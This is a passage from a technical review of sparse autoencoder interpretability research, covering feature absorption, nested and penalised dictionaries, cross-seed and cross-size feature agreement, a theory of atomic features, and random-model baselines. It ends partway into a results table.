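
$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, so training can start with two correct latents and move towards absorption in small steps that each lower the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the directions need not have length one. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only one family of solutions, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. But Dorrell's optimality condition rules out the correct pair of latents, which leaves absorption and splitting as the likely alternatives.

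Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing in a small test with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature appeared only together with another, the general latent stopped activating whenever the specific one was active, even though there was a latent for every feature. This also happened in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, because using one latent instead of two frees the other to reconstruct something else.

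If the parent's strength varies, the combined latent fits only one ratio of parent to child, and the parent latent must make up the difference. In one test, the parent latent's activation was 1.00 when the parent was alone and 0.22 when both features were at full strength. It was inactive when the child was present and the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. They found a milder form even when the child sometimes appeared without the parent.

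### Splitting that does no harm

A general feature can also split without leaving gaps. In a dictionary for layer 0, one latent was for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another was for tokens that start with a capital "L". Combining the two gives the general feature.

Chanin and colleagues detected such splits with sparse probing. For L, a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each further latent added less than 0.01, so two latents recovered most of what the dictionary could offer. With absorption, a few latents are not enough, because recovering "starts with S" completely would require the S latent, the "short" latent and every other word-specific latent that has absorbed the feature. Descriptions of the word-specific latents would probably mention the words and not their spelling.

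### Measuring how often it happens

Chanin and colleagues calculated an absorption rate for each letter as follows:

1. Find the letter's main latents, adding another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much the model's answer depends on each active latent.
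4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classified correctly.

The average absorption rate reached about 35% in some Gemma Scope dictionaries. It was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries, with no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) confirmed the trends with dictionary size and sparsity in a separate set of SAEs with three dictionary sizes. Chanin and colleagues only compared dictionaries with up to 65,000 latents, and the increase with size may not continue in much larger ones.

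The rate is probably too low in one respect, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the letter, but Shi and colleagues note that the researchers set the thresholds by hand and did not estimate how often the method counts a word as absorbed when it is not. The method also stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt and changing the activation at the word itself has little effect.

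Recall can be low without absorption when a dictionary has no latent for the letter. *A Geometric View* also found this in ReLU autoencoders with an L0 below about 50. The latents closest to a letter were active on only 9–70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the letter on the rest.

Allowing more active latents reduces absorption, which fits the earlier evidence that an L0 in the tens is too low for Gemma. But it also makes letter latents less precise. Their F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, and the best value varied by letter. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity is not enough to solve the problem.

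### Using a latent as a detector

The texts that activate a latent do not show which cases it misses. Someone who read many texts that activate the S latent would see words beginning with S and reasonably conclude that it detects all such words. Chanin and colleagues worry about the same mistake with latents for bias or deception, where it would be more serious.

The gaps are also systematic. If a latent is always inactive on one kind of case, collecting more text does not help. Absorption may also explain part of the decline in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in larger dictionaries.

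Editing a model through its latents has a similar problem. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name a different first letter by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and the latent for another letter to its usual value. This worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. It worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. That is consistent with word-specific latents often carrying the letter, since switching off the letter's own latent would then leave the information in place.

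### Training nested dictionaries

If absorption results from the training loss, a different loss might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian nesting dolls. Their main autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents. It must reconstruct each activation five times, using only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all of them. The loss is the sum of the five errors:

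$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A small auxiliary term, as in Gao and colleagues' autoencoders, keeps latents alive.

The earlier parent-and-child example shows why this helps. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent latent but not the child latent. On a child input, its squared error is 1 if the parent latent is active and 2 if it is inactive. Child inputs make up 5% of the total, so absorption adds 0.05 to the average squared error. It reduces an L1 penalty weighted by $\lambda$ by only about $0.03\lambda$. Absorption would therefore lower the total loss only if $\lambda$ were above about 1.7, and a penalty that strong would shrink the coefficient of a lone feature from 1 to about 0.15.

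In one experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the general latent was inactive on both names. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a general one that was also active on both names.

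On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 5% with a nested dictionary and 49% with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. The nested dictionary needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three, but it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0, the model's predictions were about as good with either kind of reconstruction. As the nested dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, it improved or stayed level on almost all the tests, whereas other designs often got worse.

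Nesting can also distort features, because the smallest dictionary has too few latents for all of them, and small dictionaries tend to merge correlated features to reduce their error. In the parent-child example, if only the smallest dictionary's error counted, the best direction for the parent latent would tilt about 13 degrees towards the child. Including the larger dictionaries' errors reduces the tilt, but perhaps doesn't eliminate it. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add that nested dictionaries can still contain redundant latents and aren't guaranteed to learn the same useful ones in every training run.

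### Penalising similar latents

Another approach keeps a single dictionary and discourages latents from pointing in similar directions. An absorbing latent contains part of its parent's direction, so penalizing similarity should make absorption less likely. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) adds such an orthogonality penalty to the loss. To save computing time, it compares latents only within randomly chosen groups.

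Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, proposed a consistency penalty that also takes into account how latents behave over a whole batch of inputs. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar direction and adds

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2+\lVert Z_j\rVert_2\big)$$

to the loss, averaged over all latents and multiplied by a chosen weight. Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, with negative values set to zero, and $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s activations across the batch.

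In an example batch of 1,000 inputs, 200 contain only the parent and 50 contain both features. With separate latents, the sum in brackets is $\sqrt{250}+\sqrt{50}\approx22.9$. With full absorption, it is $\sqrt{200}+\sqrt{100}\approx24.1$. By contrast, the L1 penalty is lower with full absorption, at about 271 instead of 300. Separate latents are perpendicular here, so $\rho$ and the consistency penalty are both zero. With full absorption, $\rho^2$ is 0.5 and the penalty for each of the two latents is about 12.

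Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. It covers only the sum in brackets, which doesn't rise with absorption until absorption passes a certain level. With these numbers, the sum falls slightly until a third of the parent's direction has moved into the child latent. The condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked.

They compared the methods on dictionaries of 65,536 latents with an L0 of 100. The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption, and the Llama figures come from one run. Fidelity is 1 if replacing the activations with reconstructions leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it harms them as much as setting the activations to zero.

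| Method | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Fidelity, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% ± 2.4 | 0.9621 | 14.7% |
| Nested (Matryoshka) | 3.6% ± 0.7 | 0.9597 | 3.5% |
| Orthogonality penalty | 8.2% ± 2.0 | 0.9615 | 9.8% |
| Consistency penalty | 6.6% ± 1.9 | 0.9628 | 4.1% |

All three remedies reduced absorption by more than half on Gemma, and nesting reduced it the most. The intervals for the two penalties overlap, so the consistency penalty's advantage over the orthogonality penalty is uncertain. The BatchTopK baseline had a much lower absorption rate here than the 49% Bussmann and colleagues reported for the same layer and dictionary size, probably because 100 latents were active instead of 40.

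The losses in fidelity are small. Nesting damaged Gemma's predictions about 6% more than BatchTopK did, but slightly less at layer 20. Jin and colleagues set the consistency penalty to the largest strength that did not measurably reduce fidelity. Doubling that strength lowered absorption from 5.9% to 4.3% in a single run but increased the damage by about 29%. Applying the penalty to all pairs of latents, rather than only nearest neighbours, lowered absorption to 2.6% but reduced fidelity even more.

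It is a little surprising that penalties on similarity work this well, because the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the letter's direction, and a penalty aimed at nearly parallel latents would hardly affect it. Absorption rates also vary. At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, the rate was only 0.7% with BatchTopK, so any remedy had little to improve.

### Whether the letter is a unit of the model

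Absorption is an error only if the model has a separate general feature that the latent should match. The probe shows that one direction is enough to predict the first letter of many words, but not that Gemma builds its activations from separate parts for "starts with S" and "short". Gemma might store all its information about "short", including the spelling, along a single direction that partly overlaps with the direction for the letter. In that case, the absorbing latent would match how Gemma represents the word, and a dictionary with separate latents for the letter and the word would impose a hierarchy that Gemma does not have.

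It may not be possible to tell from activations alone which of these possibilities is correct. If the word and its first letter always occur together at the same relative strength, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. Shi and colleagues make the related point that nested training imposes a hierarchy in advance and does not show that the model uses one. The penalties also favour perpendicular directions, even where the model's own features overlap. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

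The test on "short" is some evidence that the letter matters separately, because removing only the letter's direction from the latent removed its effect on Gemma's answer. But this detailed test covered one latent in one dictionary, on a prompt that asked about spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the measurement from letters to families of concepts, but it still compares latents with a probe's direction, so it cannot show whether the model treats those concepts as separate units.

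## Do dictionaries of different sizes find the same features?

Activations alone may not show whether a latent such as "starts with S" matches a separate unit of the model. An indirect test is to retrain the dictionary with a different size, random starting point or training text and see whether the same latent appears again. If a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, separately trained dictionaries should agree on many of them. If they rarely agreed, it would be hard to believe that they recover the model's features. Agreement doesn't prove that they do, however, because two autoencoders with the same loss can make the same mistake, such as merging two features that always occur together.

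### What counts as the same latent

Latents have no fixed order, so researchers must work out which latent in one dictionary corresponds to which in another. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three such measures. The first is the average similarity between each latent and its closest match, and the second is the share of latents whose similarity to their closest match exceeds 0.7. The third and strictest measure pairs latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counts as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings and both similarities exceed 0.7.

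A similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But two directions can be 45 degrees apart and still reach 0.7. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for the feature $f_1$, and another has a latent that combines it equally with a perpendicular feature $f_2$, giving $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$. The two latents have a similarity of 0.707, so they count as a match. A second check is to compare the inputs on which the latents are active.

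### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of parts that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small, using an L1 penalty, and also used two dictionaries from Gemma Scope.

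Their first method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the effect on reconstruction. Suppose the smaller dictionary leaves an error $e$ on some input, and the new latent adds $a$ times its direction $d$, which has length one. The squared error changes by

$$\lVert e-a\,d\rVert^2-\lVert e\rVert^2 \;=\; a^2-2a\,\langle e,d\rangle$$

If the smaller dictionary's reconstruction leaves out this part of the activation entirely, then $\langle e,d\rangle=a$ and the squared error falls by $a^2$. If the reconstruction already includes this part, then $\langle e,d\rangle=0$ and the squared error rises by $a^2$, because this part is now counted twice.

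*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask's earlier post about the same project, gives the results of adding each of 1,536 latents to the dictionary of 768.

| Closest match in the smaller dictionary | Latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Leask and colleagues call the 657 dissimilar latents novel. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.35. Adding all the novel latents together lowered the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%, about half the improvement the full larger dictionary achieves. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some information altogether.

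The other 879 latents mostly repeat what the smaller dictionary already represents. When the researchers replaced the smaller dictionary's corresponding latents with these, the error usually rose a little, but fewer latents were active. Some of these latents come from splitting. For example, the 768-latent dictionary has one latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-latent dictionary has latents for individual days.

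If all 768 old latents survived in some form, 879 latents in the larger dictionary cover what those 768 covered, and most of the added latents point in new directions. This is encouraging, but the dictionaries are very small and the count depends on the threshold. Bussmann and Leask call their threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and for Gemma Scope the dividing line was closer to 0.4.

### Taking latents apart

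Some latents in the larger dictionaries were similar to several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, though they add no information.

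To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, split into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked that latent's description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that latents in a large dictionary are partly combinations of latents from a small one.

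But the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Absorption would produce the same pattern even if GPT-2 had a separate feature for Einstein, because the second autoencoder would find the absorbed general direction and might leave Einstein's own direction in the error. The experiment is good evidence that specific latents contain general directions, but it doesn't rule out that they also contain specific directions of their own.

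Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete dictionary of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They tested only two models, and none of their dictionaries was very large.

### Changing only the random seed

Dictionaries of different sizes might contain different features just because one has room for more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the size fixed and changed only the random seed, which determines an autoencoder's starting weights. They trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of one block of neurons in Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents by a strict measure that compares both encoder and decoder directions. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents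 trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner under another seed was active on fragments of unrelated words. Any single dictionary therefore misses interpretable latents that another training run would have found.

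Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more be active, and rose with longer training. It was higher for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be taken as a full list of the features a model uses.

Leask and colleagues had found much more agreement on GPT-2, where 94% of latents had a match with similarity above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same size. Their measure was looser because it used only decoder directions and let several latents share one match. But Paulo and Belrose got almost the same result when they used closest matches instead of one-to-one pairing, so the pairing rule probably explains little of the gap. The L1 penalty and the smaller dictionaries are more likely causes.

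Some of the disagreement comes from too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents had a strict match there. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Reconstruction error can therefore be low long before the latents stabilize. The paper also proves that dictionaries trained on more and more data converge on the same latents if, among other conditions, training reaches the best possible dictionary and only one such dictionary exists. More data is not enough when several dictionaries are equally good, and Paulo and Belrose found wide disagreement even after 8 billion tokens.

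*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and were mostly rare latents tied to particular words or spellings. In a test with planted features, runs with different seeds recovered the same small subspace but different directions within it. A curved feature could cause this, because sets of latents rotated to different angles can cover its surface about equally well. In that case, counting unmatched latents would overstate how much two dictionaries differ.

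### A theory with a fixed set of features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the opposite assumption and ask what dictionaries should look like if a fixed set of features exists. They suppose that every activation is exactly

$$f(x)=A\,z(x)$$

where $A$ has $M$ columns of length one, its feature directions, and $z(x)$ contains at most $K$ nonzero strengths, none of them negative. They also require a constant $\gamma>0$ such that

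$$\lVert Av\rVert\;\geq\;\gamma\,\lVert v\rVert$$

for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This strengthens the condition in the classical uniqueness theorems, since it keeps small sets of directions well away from being dependent.

Now suppose another dictionary, with $m$ latents of which at most $k$ are active, meets the same requirement and reconstructs every activation exactly. If the inputs include enough variation within every combination of $K$ features, their uniqueness theorem states that

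- $k$ cannot be smaller than $K$, however large the other dictionary is;
- if $m=M$ and $k=K$, the two dictionaries are the same apart from the order of their latents;
- if $m<M$, then $k\geq 2K$.

The case where both numbers match is the classical result. The last statement is new. It implies that if the model uses 32 features at a time, a dictionary with even one latent too few must use at least 64 latents on some input to stay exact.

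Real dictionaries are too small and only approximate, so Peng and colleagues also prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which the $i$th most common feature is present. The average number of features on an input that rank below the $m$th is

$$T(m)=\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

Consider a dictionary of $m$ latents, with at most $K$ active, whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The theorem says that it recovers every feature for which

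$$p_i\;\geq\;C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Here "recovers" means that some latent points in nearly the right direction and some threshold on its activation nearly separates the inputs with the feature from those without it. The proof requires any two features to occur apart reasonably often, and their strengths to vary. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so a larger dictionary should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

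### How many features the theorem guarantees

Suppose that frequency falls with rank as $p_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1. Replacing the sum with an integral gives $T(m)\propto m^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha-1)$, and the condition becomes

$$i\;\leq\;\left(\frac{\alpha-1}{C}\right)^{1/\alpha} m^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

For $\alpha=2$ and $m=131{,}072$, the power of $m$ is $\sqrt{131{,}072}\approx 362$. Without the constant $C$, the theorem therefore guarantees about 360 features in a dictionary of 131,072 latents, or less than 0.3% of its size. But with 32 active features, the steps of the proof give a $C$ above $10^{3000}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any dictionary that people could train.

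The feature frequencies may not suit the theorem either. At $\alpha=1$, which is Zipf's law, the power of $m$ is zero, so the guarantee no longer grows with dictionary size. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents below 1 for Gemma Scope latents, although latents may not be as common as the features they represent.

Dictionaries do far better than this in simulations. Peng and colleagues planted 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with eight present on each input. With an exponent of 1.6, the formula gives about 17 features for a dictionary of 2,048 latents, before the constant. Yet judged by when they were active, about 94–96% of latents in dictionaries of 128 to 2,048 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary. The agreement dropped when the autoencoders could use far fewer than eight latents per input. The theorem's guarantee is much too weak to explain how well training works,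 so the theorem is most useful as a source of predictions. AI helped prove the final versions of the theorems, and the proof checker Lean has verified them.

A hierarchy breaks the requirement that, of any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other, because a labrador is always a dog. A separate theorem covers families of one parent and two children, and predicts that a large enough dictionary has a latent for each feature. It rules out absorption by assuming that a child feature is sometimes stronger than its parent. A child latent that had absorbed the parent's direction would sometimes add too much of it, and the parent latent would need a negative coefficient to correct the excess.

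### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search system can compare it with others. They collected about 90 million vectors from each of two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, and trained TopK dictionaries at nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. They call a latent persistent if it has a one-to-one match in every larger dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. They also trained three of the Gemini dictionaries again with a different seed.

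| Size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched under another seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The test is stricter in the rows for smaller dictionaries. A latent in the dictionary of 512 needs a match in eight larger dictionaries, while one in the dictionary of 32,768 needs a match in only two. Even so, about 70% of latents at size 4,096 persist through five successive doublings, which fits poorly with the idea that general latents keep breaking up as dictionaries grow. Comparing activations instead of directions gave persistence at that size of 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron, so most of the matches can't be mixtures that happen to pass the 45-degree test.

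Common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

The team also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, such as those with and without material from Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of these dictionaries, or between 25% and 57% counting only matches where no other direction was nearly as close. For principal components, at most 15% matched and the median was 1%, so similar text alone does not make every method find the same directions.

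An earlier version of the work, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also predicts that different embedding models share features. The directions of two models are not comparable, so the test correlates their latents' activations on the same texts. Of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary, about 11,000 (8%) had a match in the Nemotron dictionary with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches include latents for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings, but most latents had no match even at the lower threshold.

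### The letter that disappears and returns

Peng and colleagues tested the prediction about hierarchies with words and their first letters, cities and their countries and continents, and species and their biological groups. For each category, they found the latent that identified it best and scored that latent on held-out examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, one of the two largest dictionaries had the highest average score. The largest Gemini dictionary also had both general and specific latents, such as ones for food, potatoes and hash browns.

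The progression was less direct for the letter A. The table shows how many words with each beginning activated the main latent for A in three Gemini dictionaries.

| Size | Active latents ($k$) | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, separate latents fired on most of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", instead of the general one. Their directions contained part of the direction for A. In the largest dictionary, the general latent reappeared alongside the two-letter latents.

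Peng and colleagues increased $k$ along with dictionary size, from 32 in the four smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest, so the larger size may not explain the return. When they also used a $k$ of 128 in the smaller dictionaries, the dip vanished. The general latent had been lost because the dictionary grew while $k$ stayed at 32, and allowing more active latents was enough to keep it. The experiment provides no evidence that further growth alone would recover the latent in a dictionary whose $k$ is too low.

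Raising $k$ can reduce persistence. When it went from 32 to 128 in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents, persistence fell from 72.6% to 58.7%, though the larger dictionaries in the comparison kept their original settings. This fits the earlier finding with planted features that the best $k$ grows with the dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose's result that two seeds agree less when more latents are active. Although too small a $k$ hides general features behind specific ones, the autoencoder's directions seem to be less constrained when $k$ is too large.

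### How far the two sides conflict

Much of the disagreement is over whether to compare the share of latents that match or their number. In the Gemini dictionaries, as size increased from 4,096 to 32,768, the share that matched under another seed fell from 87.0% to 54.5%, but the number rose from 3,564 to 17,856. The larger dictionary had 28,672 more latents and about 14,300 more matches, so roughly half of the growth was reproducible. Paulo and Belrose saw a similar decline in the share and took it to mean that dictionaries diverge as they grow. The share would fall and the number would rise if larger dictionaries contained more common latents that recur across seeds, along with rare ones that often don't.

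Part of the apparent effect of dictionary size may also come from changing the random seed. At size 32,768, 48.5% of latents had a match in both larger dictionaries, slightly below the 54.5% that had a match when only the seed changed. Studies that compare two sizes without a second seed can therefore attribute seed differences to size. At size 512, the gap was much wider, with 59.2% matched in both larger dictionaries and 91.8% matched under another seed, so size clearly matters for very small dictionaries.

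Researchers disagree about which latents are basic. Leask and colleagues treat latents in large dictionaries as compounds of those in small ones, while Peng and colleagues claim the reverse. In Peng and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 latents, one responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and their largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. They rebuilt the smaller dictionary's latent as a combination of 17 latents from the largest dictionary, with a squared error of about 5%.

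Breaking one dictionary's directions into the other's cannot settle which division is better, because one can often write either set in terms of the other. Looking at what activates the latents helps more. The "transform" latent mixes things that share little but a word, so the larger dictionary seems to give the better division. For the blue square, the six simpler latents seem better. A single dictionary could contain both kinds of compound. It might merge rare features because it has too few latents, and also give common combinations their own latents so that fewer are active at once.

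Features found by only one training run are common enough that a single dictionary can't be a complete list. But about 70% of the latents at size 4,096 reappear in every larger dictionary, which would not happen if latents were arbitrary products of the random seed or the dictionary size.

### From embeddings to text-generating models

The best evidence that features persist across dictionary sizes comes from embedding models, which do not generate text. Their training rewards placing related texts close together, which probably favours features for topics, such as jazz or cheese. The residual stream of a text-generating model also contains grammar, partly finished computations and information about what comes next, and these may not break down as neatly into a sparse sum of features.

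The vectors in these tests were also the models' final output, so no later layers used them. Researchers therefore couldn't check whether replacing a vector with its reconstruction damages next-token predictions, or whether changing one latent alters later computations, as they can with vectors from the middle layers of GPT-2 or Gemma. A persistent latent in an embedding model may describe the texts well without showing anything about how a language model computes.

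The available figures for text-generating models are mostly lower, but they come from different tests. The test behind the 30% for Llama 3 8B, for example, required both encoder and decoder directions to agree, whereas the persistence figures used only the decoder. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next place to test their theory. Such a test would need several seeds at each size and would have to vary $k$ separately from size to avoid mixing up the two effects again.

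## Random baselines and probes: is the sparse dictionary doing the work?

Two dictionaries may agree only because they were trained on the same text. A latent for potatoes might then reflect how people use the word rather than anything the model has learned. The scoring method might also be too lenient, or almost any sparse code for text might produce latents that a person can name. To tell these explanations apart, some researchers have replaced parts of the system with random numbers and repeated the usual measurements. Others have compared dictionaries with simpler methods on practical tasks.

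### Dictionaries for models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on randomized versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. They also used Pythia before its first training step. As a negative control, they used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the input vectors did not identify the tokens.

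They picked 100 latents at random from each dictionary, and a language model described each one from the examples that activated it most strongly. The model then received texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. The score is the AUC, the chance that a true case ranks above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1.

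For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the random versions overlapped with those of the trained model, while the negative control scored close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' results on a one-layer model, where interpretability scores differed between trained and random weights.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself provides the structure. Any particular word is absent from most text, so the input is already sparse. Suppose the input to a layer is $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse code, the columns of $D$ are directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

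$$Wx=(WD)\,z+W\varepsilon$$

The sparse code $z$ is unchanged, and only the directions differ. A random model can therefore preserve each word's identity in a form that an SAE can recover. Random networks may also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed pure noise through a small random network, an SAE could encode the output almost as sparsely as it encoded the output from sparse data. They leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

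The latents differed between the trained and random models. In the fully random 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have only the token in common. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features, but stayed low in the random models. Latents that responded to many tokens usually had poor descriptions in the random models, but some in the trained model had good ones.

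A high average score is therefore not evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. But this does not account for latents such as the one for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activity no single token explains. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they cite a chess experiment in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare in the data, so sparse input alone may not reveal it.

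Dictionary size made little difference to the scores. In a model with 160 million parameters, the comparison was similar for dictionaries with 16 to 128 times as many latents as dimensions. In a model with a billion parameters, a dictionary with only twice as many latents as dimensions, and four latents active at a time, reconstructed activations much worse, but its latents were about as easy to describe.

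Averaging over latents can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a dictionary in which most latents each respond to one pair of words, and a few uninterpretable latents do the rest of the reconstruction. Suppose 99,000 latents are interpretable and 1,000 are not, and a typical token activates one interpretable latent and 50 uninterpretable ones. Then 99% of the latents are interpretable, but only about 2% of those active on a typical token are. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active. This is especially important for large dictionaries, which have many rare latents.

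### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
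- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random and never change, but the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for each concept, and guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, an experimenter changes latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak. The editing score averages success at altering the first fact and at preserving the others.

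| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
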